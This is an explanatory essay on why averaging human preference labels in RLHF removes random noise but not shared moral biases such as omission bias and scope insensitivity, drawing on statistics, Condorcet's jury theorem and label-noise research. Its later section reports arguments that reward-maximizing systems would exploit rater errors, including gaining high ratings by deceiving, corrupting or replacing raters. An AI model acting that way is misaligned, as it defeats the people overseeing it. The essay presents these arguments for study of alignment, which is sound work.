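# Shared moral biases and random noise in averaged human labels

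## How human labels are combined, and what averaging removes

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. They pay many people to judge an assistant's answers, combine those judgments, and adjust the assistant to produce the kind of answer that rates well overall. Combining the judgments removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most people make in the same direction. Psychologists have found several likely examples of these shared mistakes in moral judgment.

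Suppose a thousand people read about a doctor during a flu epidemic that will kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill 5 of every 10,000. Each person rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly the doctor ought to give the vaccine. One answers 95 and another 20, perhaps because one is tired, misread a number or has a low opinion of doctors. Differences like these mostly cancel in the average. But many of the thousand may also feel that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. That feeling lowers all of their ratings, so averaging does not remove its effect.

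### From a label to a trained assistant

A rater is a person who judges items for a dataset, and a label is one of their judgments. When developers train an assistant, the label is usually a choice rather than a score. The rater sees a question and two answers written by an AI system, and marks the better one. In the vaccine case, one answer might advise the doctor to vaccinate and the other to hold off. A large collection of these choices is called a preference dataset.

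The usual method for turning these choices into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe it in three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on well-chosen examples of questions and answers.
2. They train a reward model on the preference dataset. This is a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, and training pushes it to give higher numbers to the answers that raters chose.
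3. They train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of stage 1.

Labels are combined, or aggregated, on the way into stage 2. Some developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep the majority choice or the mean score. Others fit the reward model to every label directly, without averaging. This has much the same effect because a reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot match both sides' preferences when raters disagree. If six raters in ten prefer the answer that withholds the vaccine, the best-fitting scores predict a 60% preference for it.

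According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the standard justification for combining labels is that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so enough labels will approximate that preference. Whether this works depends on the kind of error in the labels. The examples below use ratings from 0 to 100 because the arithmetic is easier to follow than with choices between pairs.

### Noise and shared bias

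*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, explains the distinction between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. On each team, five people share a rifle and fire one shot each. One team is noisy because its shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye. Another is biased because its shots land close together but well off to one side, as if the rifle had a bent gunsight.

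Noise is error that varies from rater to rater, or from one occasion to the next, and averages zero. In the excerpt's software example, developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average.

Shared bias is error in the same direction across most raters, so it does not average to zero. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in which the right answer is known. The study used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of a given group, such as women. Other people then guessed what share of the group would find each comment toxic. Their guesses were systematically too low.

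In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that "bias" can mean either the average of a set of errors or a psychological mechanism that inclines a person toward some mistake. Omission bias and scope insensitivity are mechanisms, and they produce a shared bias in the first, statistical sense only if they move raters in the same direction.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. The vaccine case above follows an experiment that the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran in 1990. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises it. Subjects imagined that their own child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu, and named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival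 should accept any figure below 10. Most subjects answered well below 9. These subjects averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

In another experiment that Baron and Ritov describe, subjects read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows which salad dressing would make him ill. In one ending the player recommends the dressing, and in the other the opponent chooses it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. Ten of 33 subjects judged the player worse when he recommended it, and none judged him worse when he kept quiet. Most subjects showed no preference, but the group's mean still shifted because nobody leaned in the opposite direction to balance the ten.

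Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a benefit or harm almost the same however many are affected. The standard example is from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study Exxon commissioned after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were dying. Three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The amount people would pay did not rise with the number of birds. Each version had roughly 400 respondents on average, so a small sample does not explain the result.

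### The error of an average

The split between noise and shared bias can be written as a sum. For rater *i*,

rating = t + b + eᵢ

Here t is the target value the rating is supposed to measure, b is the shared bias, and eᵢ is rater i's individual error, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates individual error into stable differences between raters and changes within one rater. A rater without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, while a distracted rater may get an easy question about Venus right once and wrong the next time. Asking one rater repeatedly averages out only the changes within that rater, while asking many raters also averages out the stable differences, provided they balance. The paper also includes a component that belongs to the item, such as an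 ambiguity that misleads even careful raters, and this component behaves like b.

Now average n ratings. Every rating contains the same t and the same b, so the average contains them in full:

average = t + b + (mean of the n individual errors)

The average therefore misses the target by b plus the mean individual error. Squaring that and taking its expected value gives three terms: b², the expected square of the mean individual error, and a cross term, which is 2b times the expected mean individual error. The cross term vanishes because individual errors have an average of zero. If the errors are also independent of one another, the variance of their mean is s²/n. What remains is

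mean squared error = b² + s²/n

For a single rater, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, which *Noise* calls the error equation. Kahneman described the equation to Nesterak as completely trivial and yet extremely important. The book credits mean squared error to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss in the late 1700s, according to Hai-Jew (2023) in *Book review*.

Suppose the target value in the vaccine case is 70, the shared bias is −10 and the individual spread is 20. For a single rater, the mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500, and its square root, the typical error, is about 22.4 points. With 100 raters, the mean squared error falls to 100 + 4 = 104 and the typical error to 10.2. With 10,000 raters, they fall to 100.04 and 10.0. As the number of raters grows, the average converges on 60, which is still 10 points below the target.

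Noise is initially larger than bias in this example, 400 against 100, which fits Kahneman's suspicion that noise often does more damage than bias. His cases mostly involve a single person making a decision, such as an insurance underwriter or a judge passing sentence, whereas a preference dataset pools many people's judgments. In this example, noise and bias contribute equally to the error with four raters, and bias contributes most of it with more than four. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error by about 0.2 points, while halving the bias with 100 raters would reduce it from 10.2 to 5.4.

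The shared bias b is the same for all raters but varies from question to question. Omission bias does not affect a rater's comparison of two recipes, and scope insensitivity presumably distorts ratings more as the numbers at stake grow. A developer therefore cannot correct every rating by adding the same figure.

Second, the target of 70 is an assumption. Hai-Jew quotes a warning in *Noise* that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since these may have no true value. A rating of what a doctor ought to do looks like an evaluative judgment. The choice of target can also determine whether the ratings have a shared bias at all. Amin and colleagues use the average of what a group's members think as the target, so the members' own ratings have no shared bias relative to it, by definition.

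### When raters' errors move together

The term s²/n applies only when raters are independent, which they rarely are. They may work for the same contractor, read the same instructions and follow the same news. If a vaccine injury is in the news during the week of labelling, a whole batch of ratings may be lower than it would have been a month later.

To see the effect, split each individual error into a common part, which is identical for everyone in the batch, and a private part. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors. The common part then has variance r·s² and each private part has variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging shrinks the private parts and leaves the common part alone, so

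variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The error variance of the average never falls below r·s², however large n becomes. Amin and colleagues derive the same result for human raters and call this limit a "sociological floor", which they attribute to shared norms, media exposure and habits of thought. Their data on guesses about toxicity fit the formula. The error of the averaged guess fell quickly over the first few people and then levelled off, though they tested groups of ten at most.

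A convenient way to express the loss is the effective number of independent raters, meaning the number of fully independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches a limit of 1/r. The idea goes back at least to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". The table below keeps the bias of −10 and spread of 20 from the vaccine example and adds a modest correlation of 0.1.

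| Raters | Typical error, independent raters | Typical error, correlation 0.1 | Effective number at correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured how correlated the people who label preference data are. For illustration, they assume a correlation of 0.1 within clusters of 200 raters and none between clusters. A workforce of 1,000 is then equivalent to about 48 independent raters, about five times the figure in the table, because the raters form five separate clusters instead of one. Under these assumptions, recruiting from another independent pool would help far more than enlarging an existing one.

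Better measurements exist for AI judges, which are language models that developers use in place of human raters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten AI judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number describes lost precision and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

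*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine AI judges is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Repeated ratings from a single model add even less. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Human raters may well be more varied than AI models, so these figures are better evidence for the formula than for the size of r among people.

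Averaging the ratings in a single batch removes neither correlated error nor shared bias. Correlated error varies randomly from batch to batch. It might be −6 one week and +4 another, and over many separate batches it averages to zero. A shared bias is the same in every batch, say −10. The two can't be separated within a single batch. If the correct rating is 70, an average of 54 could come from a bias of −10 and a correlated error of −6, or from a bias of −16 alone. A developer who collects ratings again from other contractors, in other months and in other countries, will gradually average out the correlated error, but the shared bias will remain.

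Whether a shared moral leaning acts as a constant bias or as correlated error depends on where the developer recruits raters. A leaning peculiar to one country is a constant bias if every rater comes from that country, but a correlated error if the raters come from many countries that lean in different directions. A leaning that people have everywhere is a constant bias wherever the raters come from.

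Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate bias from correlation between raters, for choices between pairs of answers. Suppose stressful working conditions affect 20% of the labels and raise the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. The overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by 3 points, whether the raters are independent or strongly correlated. Correlation changes only how precisely anyone can measure the shift. The numbers are hypothetical, but the distinction does not depend on them.

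### Larger samples and false certainty

Adding more labels to a biased average makes it look more reliable. Researchers usually report an average with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100. In the vaccine example, ten independent raters would typically give an interval from about 48 to 72, which includes the target of 70. A hundred raters would give about 56 to 64, and 10,000 would give 59.6 to 60.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval contains the target about 65% of the time with ten raters and about 0.1% of the time with 100.

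Correlated errors also make the interval too narrow, but anyone who can estimate the correlation r can correct this by using the effective number of raters in the calculation instead of the actual number. This correction can change a conclusion. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether their AI judges favoured one side. When they treated every vote as independent, 79% of the sets gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they allowed for the dependence between votes. A shared bias has no comparable correction, because it does not affect the spread of the ratings.

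*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examines two very large surveys from the first half of 2021, one of which collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. By the end of May, that survey estimated that 70% of American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine, when the actual figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The textbook margin of error for a simple random sample of that size would be about 0.2 percentage points, but the survey was off by 17. Bradley and colleagues call this pattern the "Big Data Paradox". The error came from who answered the survey rather than from how people reason about harm, but averaging more responses doesn't remove either kind of bias.

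The researchers could see the error because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported how many people were actually vaccinated. There is no such count for checking labels on moral questions. Kahneman and colleagues compare this situation to looking at a target from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can measure how widely the shots scatter but cannot tell whether they are off to one side. A developer who checks a dataset by measuring how well its raters agree has the same problem, because the thousand raters would agree just as closely with a shared bias of −10 as with none.

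## The case that enough judges get it right

In the vaccine example, a shared bias lowered the average rating from 70 to 60. That is still above 50, the midpoint of the scale, so the raters as a group lean towards giving the vaccine. A developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better would choose correctly despite the bias. Optimists about combined judgments can therefore accept that people share some biases. They claim that a large group will usually choose correctly anyway, because people are right more often than wrong.

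### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for this claim is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and the majority wins. The theorem has two conditions:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.
- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is better than even.

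If both hold, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. After a few tosses the wrong side may be ahead, but after many the right side almost always is.

With 101 voters, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance of this is

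P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The table gives the majority's chance of being right for other group sizes and levels of accuracy.

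| Each voter is right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 49% of the time | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The harm from a shared bias therefore depends less on its size than on whether it pushes voters' accuracy below 50%. If a bias cut each voter's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the majority of 1,001 voters would still almost certainly be right. A bias a tenth as large, cutting accuracy from 51% to 49%, would lower the majority's chance of being right from 74% to 26%.

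### Questions that mislead most people

Condorcet's independence condition is unrealistic, since even voters who never confer rely on shared evidence and concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that theorists can restore independence by holding all the shared influences fixed, so that only individual differences between voters remain. But the competence condition then fails when the shared influences are misleading. For example, if a lying witness seems honest, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

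A 2013 theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for such cases. It requires only that good conditions are at least as common as equally bad ones. For example, voters must be 55% accurate at least as often as they are 45% accurate, and the same must hold for every other margin. Majority votes then still become more reliable as the group grows, up to a ceiling equal to the share of cases in which the shared influences favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

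Suppose that raters are each right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth. A single rater is right on 56% of the questions overall. The majority vote of 101 raters is right on about 79%, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. But on the remaining fifth, accuracy falls from 40% with one rater to about 2% with 101.

This is probably the most defensible form of the optimistic view. If people are right about most questions, a developer who pools their labels will be right about more of them than a typical rater. But pooling doesn't protect against errors on the kinds of question where most people lean the wrong way, and omission bias and scope insensitivity each affect particular kinds. If omission bias is an error and is strong enough to sway most raters, questions like the vaccine case belong in the misleading fifth.

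### Outvoting a biased minority

A bias that only some raters have is much less of a problem for a vote. Condorcet assumed that all voters were equally accurate. Later results, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that very large majorities are still almost always right if voters are competent on average, even when many individuals are not.

Suppose that vaccinating is the right choice, that a share s of raters always votes against acting, and that the rest vote correctly 80% of the time. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is

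0.8 × (1 − s)

If biased raters always choose the wrong label and the others are independently right 80% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more reliable only when fewer than 37.5% of them are biased. With 30% biased, 56% of votes are correct on average, and a majority of 101 raters is right about 96% of the time. With 40% biased, only 48% of votes are correct on average, and the majority is right about 30% of the time with 101 raters and about 2% of the time with 1,001.

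How large a biased minority a group can tolerate depends on how accurate the other raters are. If they are right with probability p, the limit is 1 − 1/(2p). The limit is 44% when the others are right 90% of the time, but only 17% when they are right 60% of the time, so a fairly small biased minority can decide a hard question.

The mean does not offer this protection. Suppose 30% of raters reject the vaccine and rate it 0. The other 70% give it an average rating of 70, and four in five of them rate it above 50, so 56% of all raters would vote for it. The mean rating is 0.7 × 70 = 49, just below the midpoint, so a developer who went by the mean would conclude that the raters lean slightly against the vaccine.

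In the experiments that Baron and Ritov describe, the bias sometimes affected a minority of subjects and sometimes a majority. In the tennis case, the ten subjects who judged the player worse for acting shifted the mean, but they would have lost a vote 23 to 10. In the vaccine experiment, a majority would have voted against a vaccine that killed 9 children in 10,000, even though the flu would have killed 10.

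The effect of a biased minority therefore depends on how a developer combines labels. Keeping the majority choice for each pair of answers removes the effect, while averaging scores does not. Fitting a reward model to every label falls in between. With 30% of raters biased as above, the best-fitting scores still rank the vaccinating answer higher, but they predict that 56% of raters will prefer it, compared with 80% if nobody were biased.

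### How often real crowds are right

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested how well crowds answered 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subject areas. They collected about 510,000 responses from 1,707 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the populations of countries and the calories in food, identified dog breeds and facial expressions, and predicted Academy Award winners. The researchers took the median response as the crowd's answer to a numerical question and the most popular response as its answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ranked the crowd's answer among the individual answers by accuracy.

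On single questions, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple-choice questions. Over a whole subject area, it ranked at the 86th and 87th percentiles. Individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, whereas the crowd was consistent. For example, hardly anyone was consistently good at guessing retail prices, and the crowd's rank in that area was 32 points higher over the whole area than on single questions. The gain was only 13 points for populations, which some people were consistently good at estimating.

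A crowd with a high rank did better than most of its members, but it can still be wrong. The most popular answer was correct on 72% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. More than 100 people answered each question, so small samples probably do not explain most of the crowd's errors on the other 28%.

Simoiu and colleagues also tested what happens when participants can see other people's answers. When participants saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own, the share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right fell to 67%. If the first three people happened to answer badly, the crowd did not recover, even though later participants could see how few responses the current answer was based on. Showing participants the three most recent answers, or the three most confident ones, made no significant difference. Raters who work separately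 avoid this herding, but they can still start with the same intuition.

The researchers could look up or wait for the answers to almost all the questions. The subject area closest to moral judgment mixed business ethics with negotiation and interview skills.

### Training networks on wrong labels

A model can be more accurate than its training labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed this for neural networks that classify images in an early paper, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They started with correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures for each correct one. Their best network still identified more than 90% of new digits. The best network was right 85% of the time on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with ten random labels for each correct one.

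Counting the labels makes the result less surprising. There are ten digits, so 100 random labels include about ten of each. The one guaranteed correct label brings the correct digit's total to about 11, while each wrong digit has about ten. About 90 of the 101 labels are wrong, but the correct digit is still the most common label. The wrong labels roughly cancel, as noise does in an average. Training does need more data when the labels are noisier. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correctly labelled digits with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50.

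Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* applies this result to the training of advanced AI. Its two characters are Doomimir, who expects such AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. Simplicia accepts that systematic errors in human ratings could plausibly teach a model to exploit the rating process. But networks still learn well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so she asks why biased ratings would not simply cause "a small performance reduction". She adds that a network trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic can learn a method that solves the rest. She thinks this suggests that training tends to find the intended rule, though countless other rules fit the same examples. Doomimir answers that this is "definitely not going to work" for goodness, but the dialogue breaks off before he gives his evidence.

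Simplicia's argument depends on how closely biased ratings resemble the noise in the image experiments. In one version, Rolnick and colleagues made the noise more like bias than random mislabelling is, by directing wrong labels towards particular digits, such as those a network most often confuses with the right one. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed as long as the right digit was still slightly more common than any other label, but it dropped when the leading wrong digit became about as common as the right one. They did not test cases where a wrong digit was the most common label. A network trained to predict labels would presumably learn the wrong digit in those cases.

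Structured errors therefore don't by themselves refute the optimistic view. The networks behaved much like Condorcet's voters, tolerating even lopsided errors until a wrong answer became about as common as the right one. This is encouraging for biases held by a minority of raters, but not for biases held by most raters, which the experiment did not cover.

The image experiments also differ from moral ratings in where the errors fall. The researchers chose each wrong label without regard to the particular image, so errors were spread evenly among pictures of the same digit. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) compares a neural network to a simpler method that classifies a new example by a vote among the most similar training examples. In its experiments, networks handled errors spread across the data very well but did worse when errors were concentrated among similar examples.

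The overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will learn from the labels. If 5% of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, almost every group of similar questions still has mostly correct labels. But if the wrong labels all belong to dilemmas like the vaccine case, a model that learns from similar examples will get new dilemmas of that kind wrong. A bias about acting versus not acting would concentrate errors in this way.

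*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) offers the optimist some support. The researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, whose mistakes are systematic, and were surprised to find that the strongest models copied those mistakes less than smaller models did. They suspected, however, that much depends on how easily the strong model can imitate its supervisor. They compared errors that the strong model could reproduce perfectly with purely random errors, and concluded that the structure of the mistakes, as well as their number, plays a major role. A simple bias against causing harm by action is probably much easier to imitate than a weak model's mistakes, which come from its limited ability and may be hard to copy.

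### A crowd that grew more biased

Sports betting looks like a good setting for a wise crowd, since bettors have money at stake and soon learn whether they were right. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 over a full season of professional American football. They bet against a point spread, a handicap on the stronger team. If the New England Patriots are 6.5-point favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers, a bet on the Patriots pays only if they win by at least seven points.

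The experiment used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The crowd still bet on favourites more often, even when bettors knew the spreads were tilted. This crowd failed the jury theorem's competence condition, and when most people lean towards the worse bet, adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by one of the experimenters, explains the mistake. People first ask which team will win, and the answer is usually the favourite. That impression ignores the spread, but people rarely revise it. The author also entered a prediction contest against colleagues at the Wharton business school, and every one of them picked significantly more favourites than underdogs, so expertise in related subjects evidently did not remove the intuition.

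In the experiment by Simmons and colleagues, experience did not reduce the bias either, and it grew as the season went on. The researchers suggest that the bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition. In *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Shank found a similar pattern in betting data, where the share of bets on the favourite rises as more people bet on a game. This does not establish that a bigger crowd causes more bias, since popular games may attract less careful bettors. Shank also found that the preference for favourites weakens when the spread is very small or very large.

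When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to estimate the point difference between the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans knew enough to predict well, but choosing a side prompted an intuition that ignored part of what they knew. This supports the more modest claim that a crowd can get the answer right if someone asks it the right question.

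### Moral questions without a final score

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed settling machines' moral choices by vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, they used people's answers to dilemmas about driverless cars to model each voter's preferences, then combined those preferences to choose in new dilemmas.

The jury theorem supports a proposal like this only if moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem does not need moral facts that exist apart from human beings. A standard that a society constructed would be enough, provided it existed before the vote. If the correct answer is whatever most raters choose, the majority cannot be wrong, and the theorem adds nothing.

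Even if there are correct answers, an optimist must show that raters are right more than half the time on the kind of question at issue. In football, anyone can check this by comparing the bets with the scores. In a preference dataset, a developer may see that 70% of raters prefer the answer that withholds the vaccine. The labels would look the same whether each rater was right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time. The majority of a large group would almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

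It is also unclear whether raters would improve with practice. The football bettors' bias grew even though they learned the result of every game and lost money when they were wrong, and raters who judge moral dilemmas never learn a result.

The remedy that worked in football is also harder to apply to moral questions. Fans who estimate that a team will win by four points only have to compare that figure with the spread, and nobody disputes the comparison. A developer could likewise ask raters how many children in 10,000 would die with the vaccine and how many without it. The raters would answer 5 and 10, and those who cared only about the number of deaths would conclude that the doctor should vaccinate. But a rater who believes that killing is worse than letting die could accept both figures and still oppose vaccinating.

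## The case that shared errors are learned as if they were values

In Zack Davis's dialogue, Simplicia asked why biased ratings would do more than slightly reduce an AI system's performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already given a pessimistic answer in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) will kill everyone. The answer is in item 20, which is about human raters.

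### Item 20 of Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns a distorted description of what people want. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximized the rewards people assign would kill them. A reader can accept the claim about learning without accepting the one about maximizing.

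The claim about learning follows from how developers train reward models. In the vaccine example, a model that predicts the average rating of 60 has a mean squared error of 400 against the individual ratings, while a model that predicts the correct rating of 70 has a mean squared error of 500. Training favours the prediction with the lower error, which is 60.

A model cannot learn a rule for the noise, because nothing about the question predicts it. The bias is predictable because ratings drop whenever someone would cause harm by acting, so one short rule about action and inaction would improve a model's predictions on thousands of dilemmas. This is presumably what Yudkowsky means by "compactly describable".

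Item 21 helps explain why further training would not remove the error. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training can use those failures to correct it. But a system with a distorted goal can still score well on every training case. In the vaccine example, the biased prediction matches the labels, so training has no failure to correct.

The claim about maximizing depends on what the system can do. An accurate predictor of ratings gives high scores to anything raters would overrate, including situations that nobody has rated yet. A system that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find those situations. Item 18 describes the extreme case, in which a system gets high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters.

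Yudkowsky's claim about learning covers moral biases such as omission bias, but he did not mainly have them in mind when he predicted catastrophe. He says in his preamble that "Trolley problems are not an interesting subproblem in all of this", and that he would consider alignment solved if anyone survived. An AI system that withheld the vaccine, as many people would, could meet that standard.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team commented anonymously on the list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because developers hope to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the overseer's errors. Another accepted the wording but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the feedback that matters most. The team's one-sentence summary of the item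 includes the claim about systematic errors but not the claim about maximizing. Team members often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied.

### Why slightly wrong ratings might be fatal

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre questions the alignment researcher John Wentworth about item 20. Tyre accepts that a reward model will inherit its raters' biases, but asks why a model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be catastrophic. He would expect to lose some value where the model is wrong and keep the rest.

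Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading here because it suggests that people's ratings are roughly correct. He would accept ratings that were roughly correct everywhere, but he thinks that in many situations they are extremely far from what people want. He connects this to Goodhart's law, which he describes as "about generalization, not approximation". The law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximize it.

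Tyre is not convinced. When he was 20, he tried to read as many pages as he could each day, and he drifted towards lighter, faster books. To him this looks like an ordinary imperfect measure, with no strange new situation involved. The two views may be closer than they seem. Page counts were probably a fair guide among the books he was already reading, and a poor one for light books, which he had less reason to choose before he started counting. A measure can fail badly even on familiar options if people rarely chose them before it was used.

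Wentworth's own examples are also familiar. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity do not match their memories or predictions of it very well. Queues might take up 95% of his day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. He expects mild optimization of such ratings to make people visibly well off but less happy and satisfied than they should be, and he thinks the modern economy already does this. He does not claim that mild optimization would cause extinction.

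### How much a small error can cost

Tyre suggests a definition of approximation that makes this dispute easier to test. A learned score approximates the target value if the two never differ by more than some reasonable constant. Call the constant e. Let V(x) be the target value of option x and U(x) its learned score. Suppose the system chooses option a, which has the highest score, while option b has the highest target value. Then

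V(a) ≥ U(a) − e ≥ U(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the score overstates a by at most e. The second holds because a has the highest score, and the third because the score understates b by at most e. Choosing a therefore loses at most 2e compared with choosing b, however many options there are and however thoroughly the system searches them. If scores are always within 5 points of the target, an option worth 60 could tie with one worth 70 at a score of 65, so the system could lose up to 10 points.

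Often the loss is smaller. If the score is 10 points too low for every option, the ranking does not change and the system loses nothing. In general, the loss is at most the error on the chosen option minus the error on the best one, counting an overstatement as positive. Wentworth also mentions an exception to his demand for accuracy everywhere. The score can be badly wrong about terrible options, as long as it ranks them too low for the system to choose.

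The proof supports Tyre's intuition that a small, predictable error does little harm. It also shows why Wentworth insists on accuracy across all the options. Suppose a score is nearly perfect across a million options but is highest for a disastrous one. Someone who picks at random has a one in a million chance of choosing the disaster, while a system that picks the highest score is certain to choose it.

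Strong selection for high scores can still find good options, even when there is no limit on the error. A commenter on the dialogue, who proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas, treats the score as the true value plus an error. If the two are independent and very high values are more common than very large errors, the highest-scoring options tend to be good. Another commenter objects that the error usually depends on the value. Scope insensitivity supports this objection, because scores that barely change with the number of lives at stake understate large benefits more than small ones.

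### Which moral biases stay within the limit

Omission bias might satisfy the condition. Suppose raters deduct 10 points from any option that involves causing harm through action and are otherwise correct. Every error is either −10 or 0, so the system loses at most 10 points on any one choice. It would wrongly withhold a vaccine only if vaccinating were better by 10 points or less. But the limit applies to each choice, so a system that made a million such choices could lose up to 10 points on every one.

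The deduction may also not be fixed. A typical biased subject in Ritov and Baron's experiment accepted at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children to prevent 10 deaths from flu. There are at least two explanations:

- The subject adds a fixed penalty for acting, equal to 5 deaths in 10,000.
- The subject counts each death from the vaccine as two deaths from the flu.

Both give the same answer for this flu but not for a deadlier one. If a disease would kill 1,000 children in 10,000, a subject with the fixed penalty would accept a vaccine that killed up to 995, and so would reject only vaccines that would have saved fewer than 5. A subject who counts vaccine deaths double would accept at most 500 deaths, and so could reject a vaccine that would have saved almost 500 children. Some subjects accepted no vaccine risk at all. If they answered the same way about the deadlier disease, they could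 reject a vaccine that would have saved almost all 1,000.

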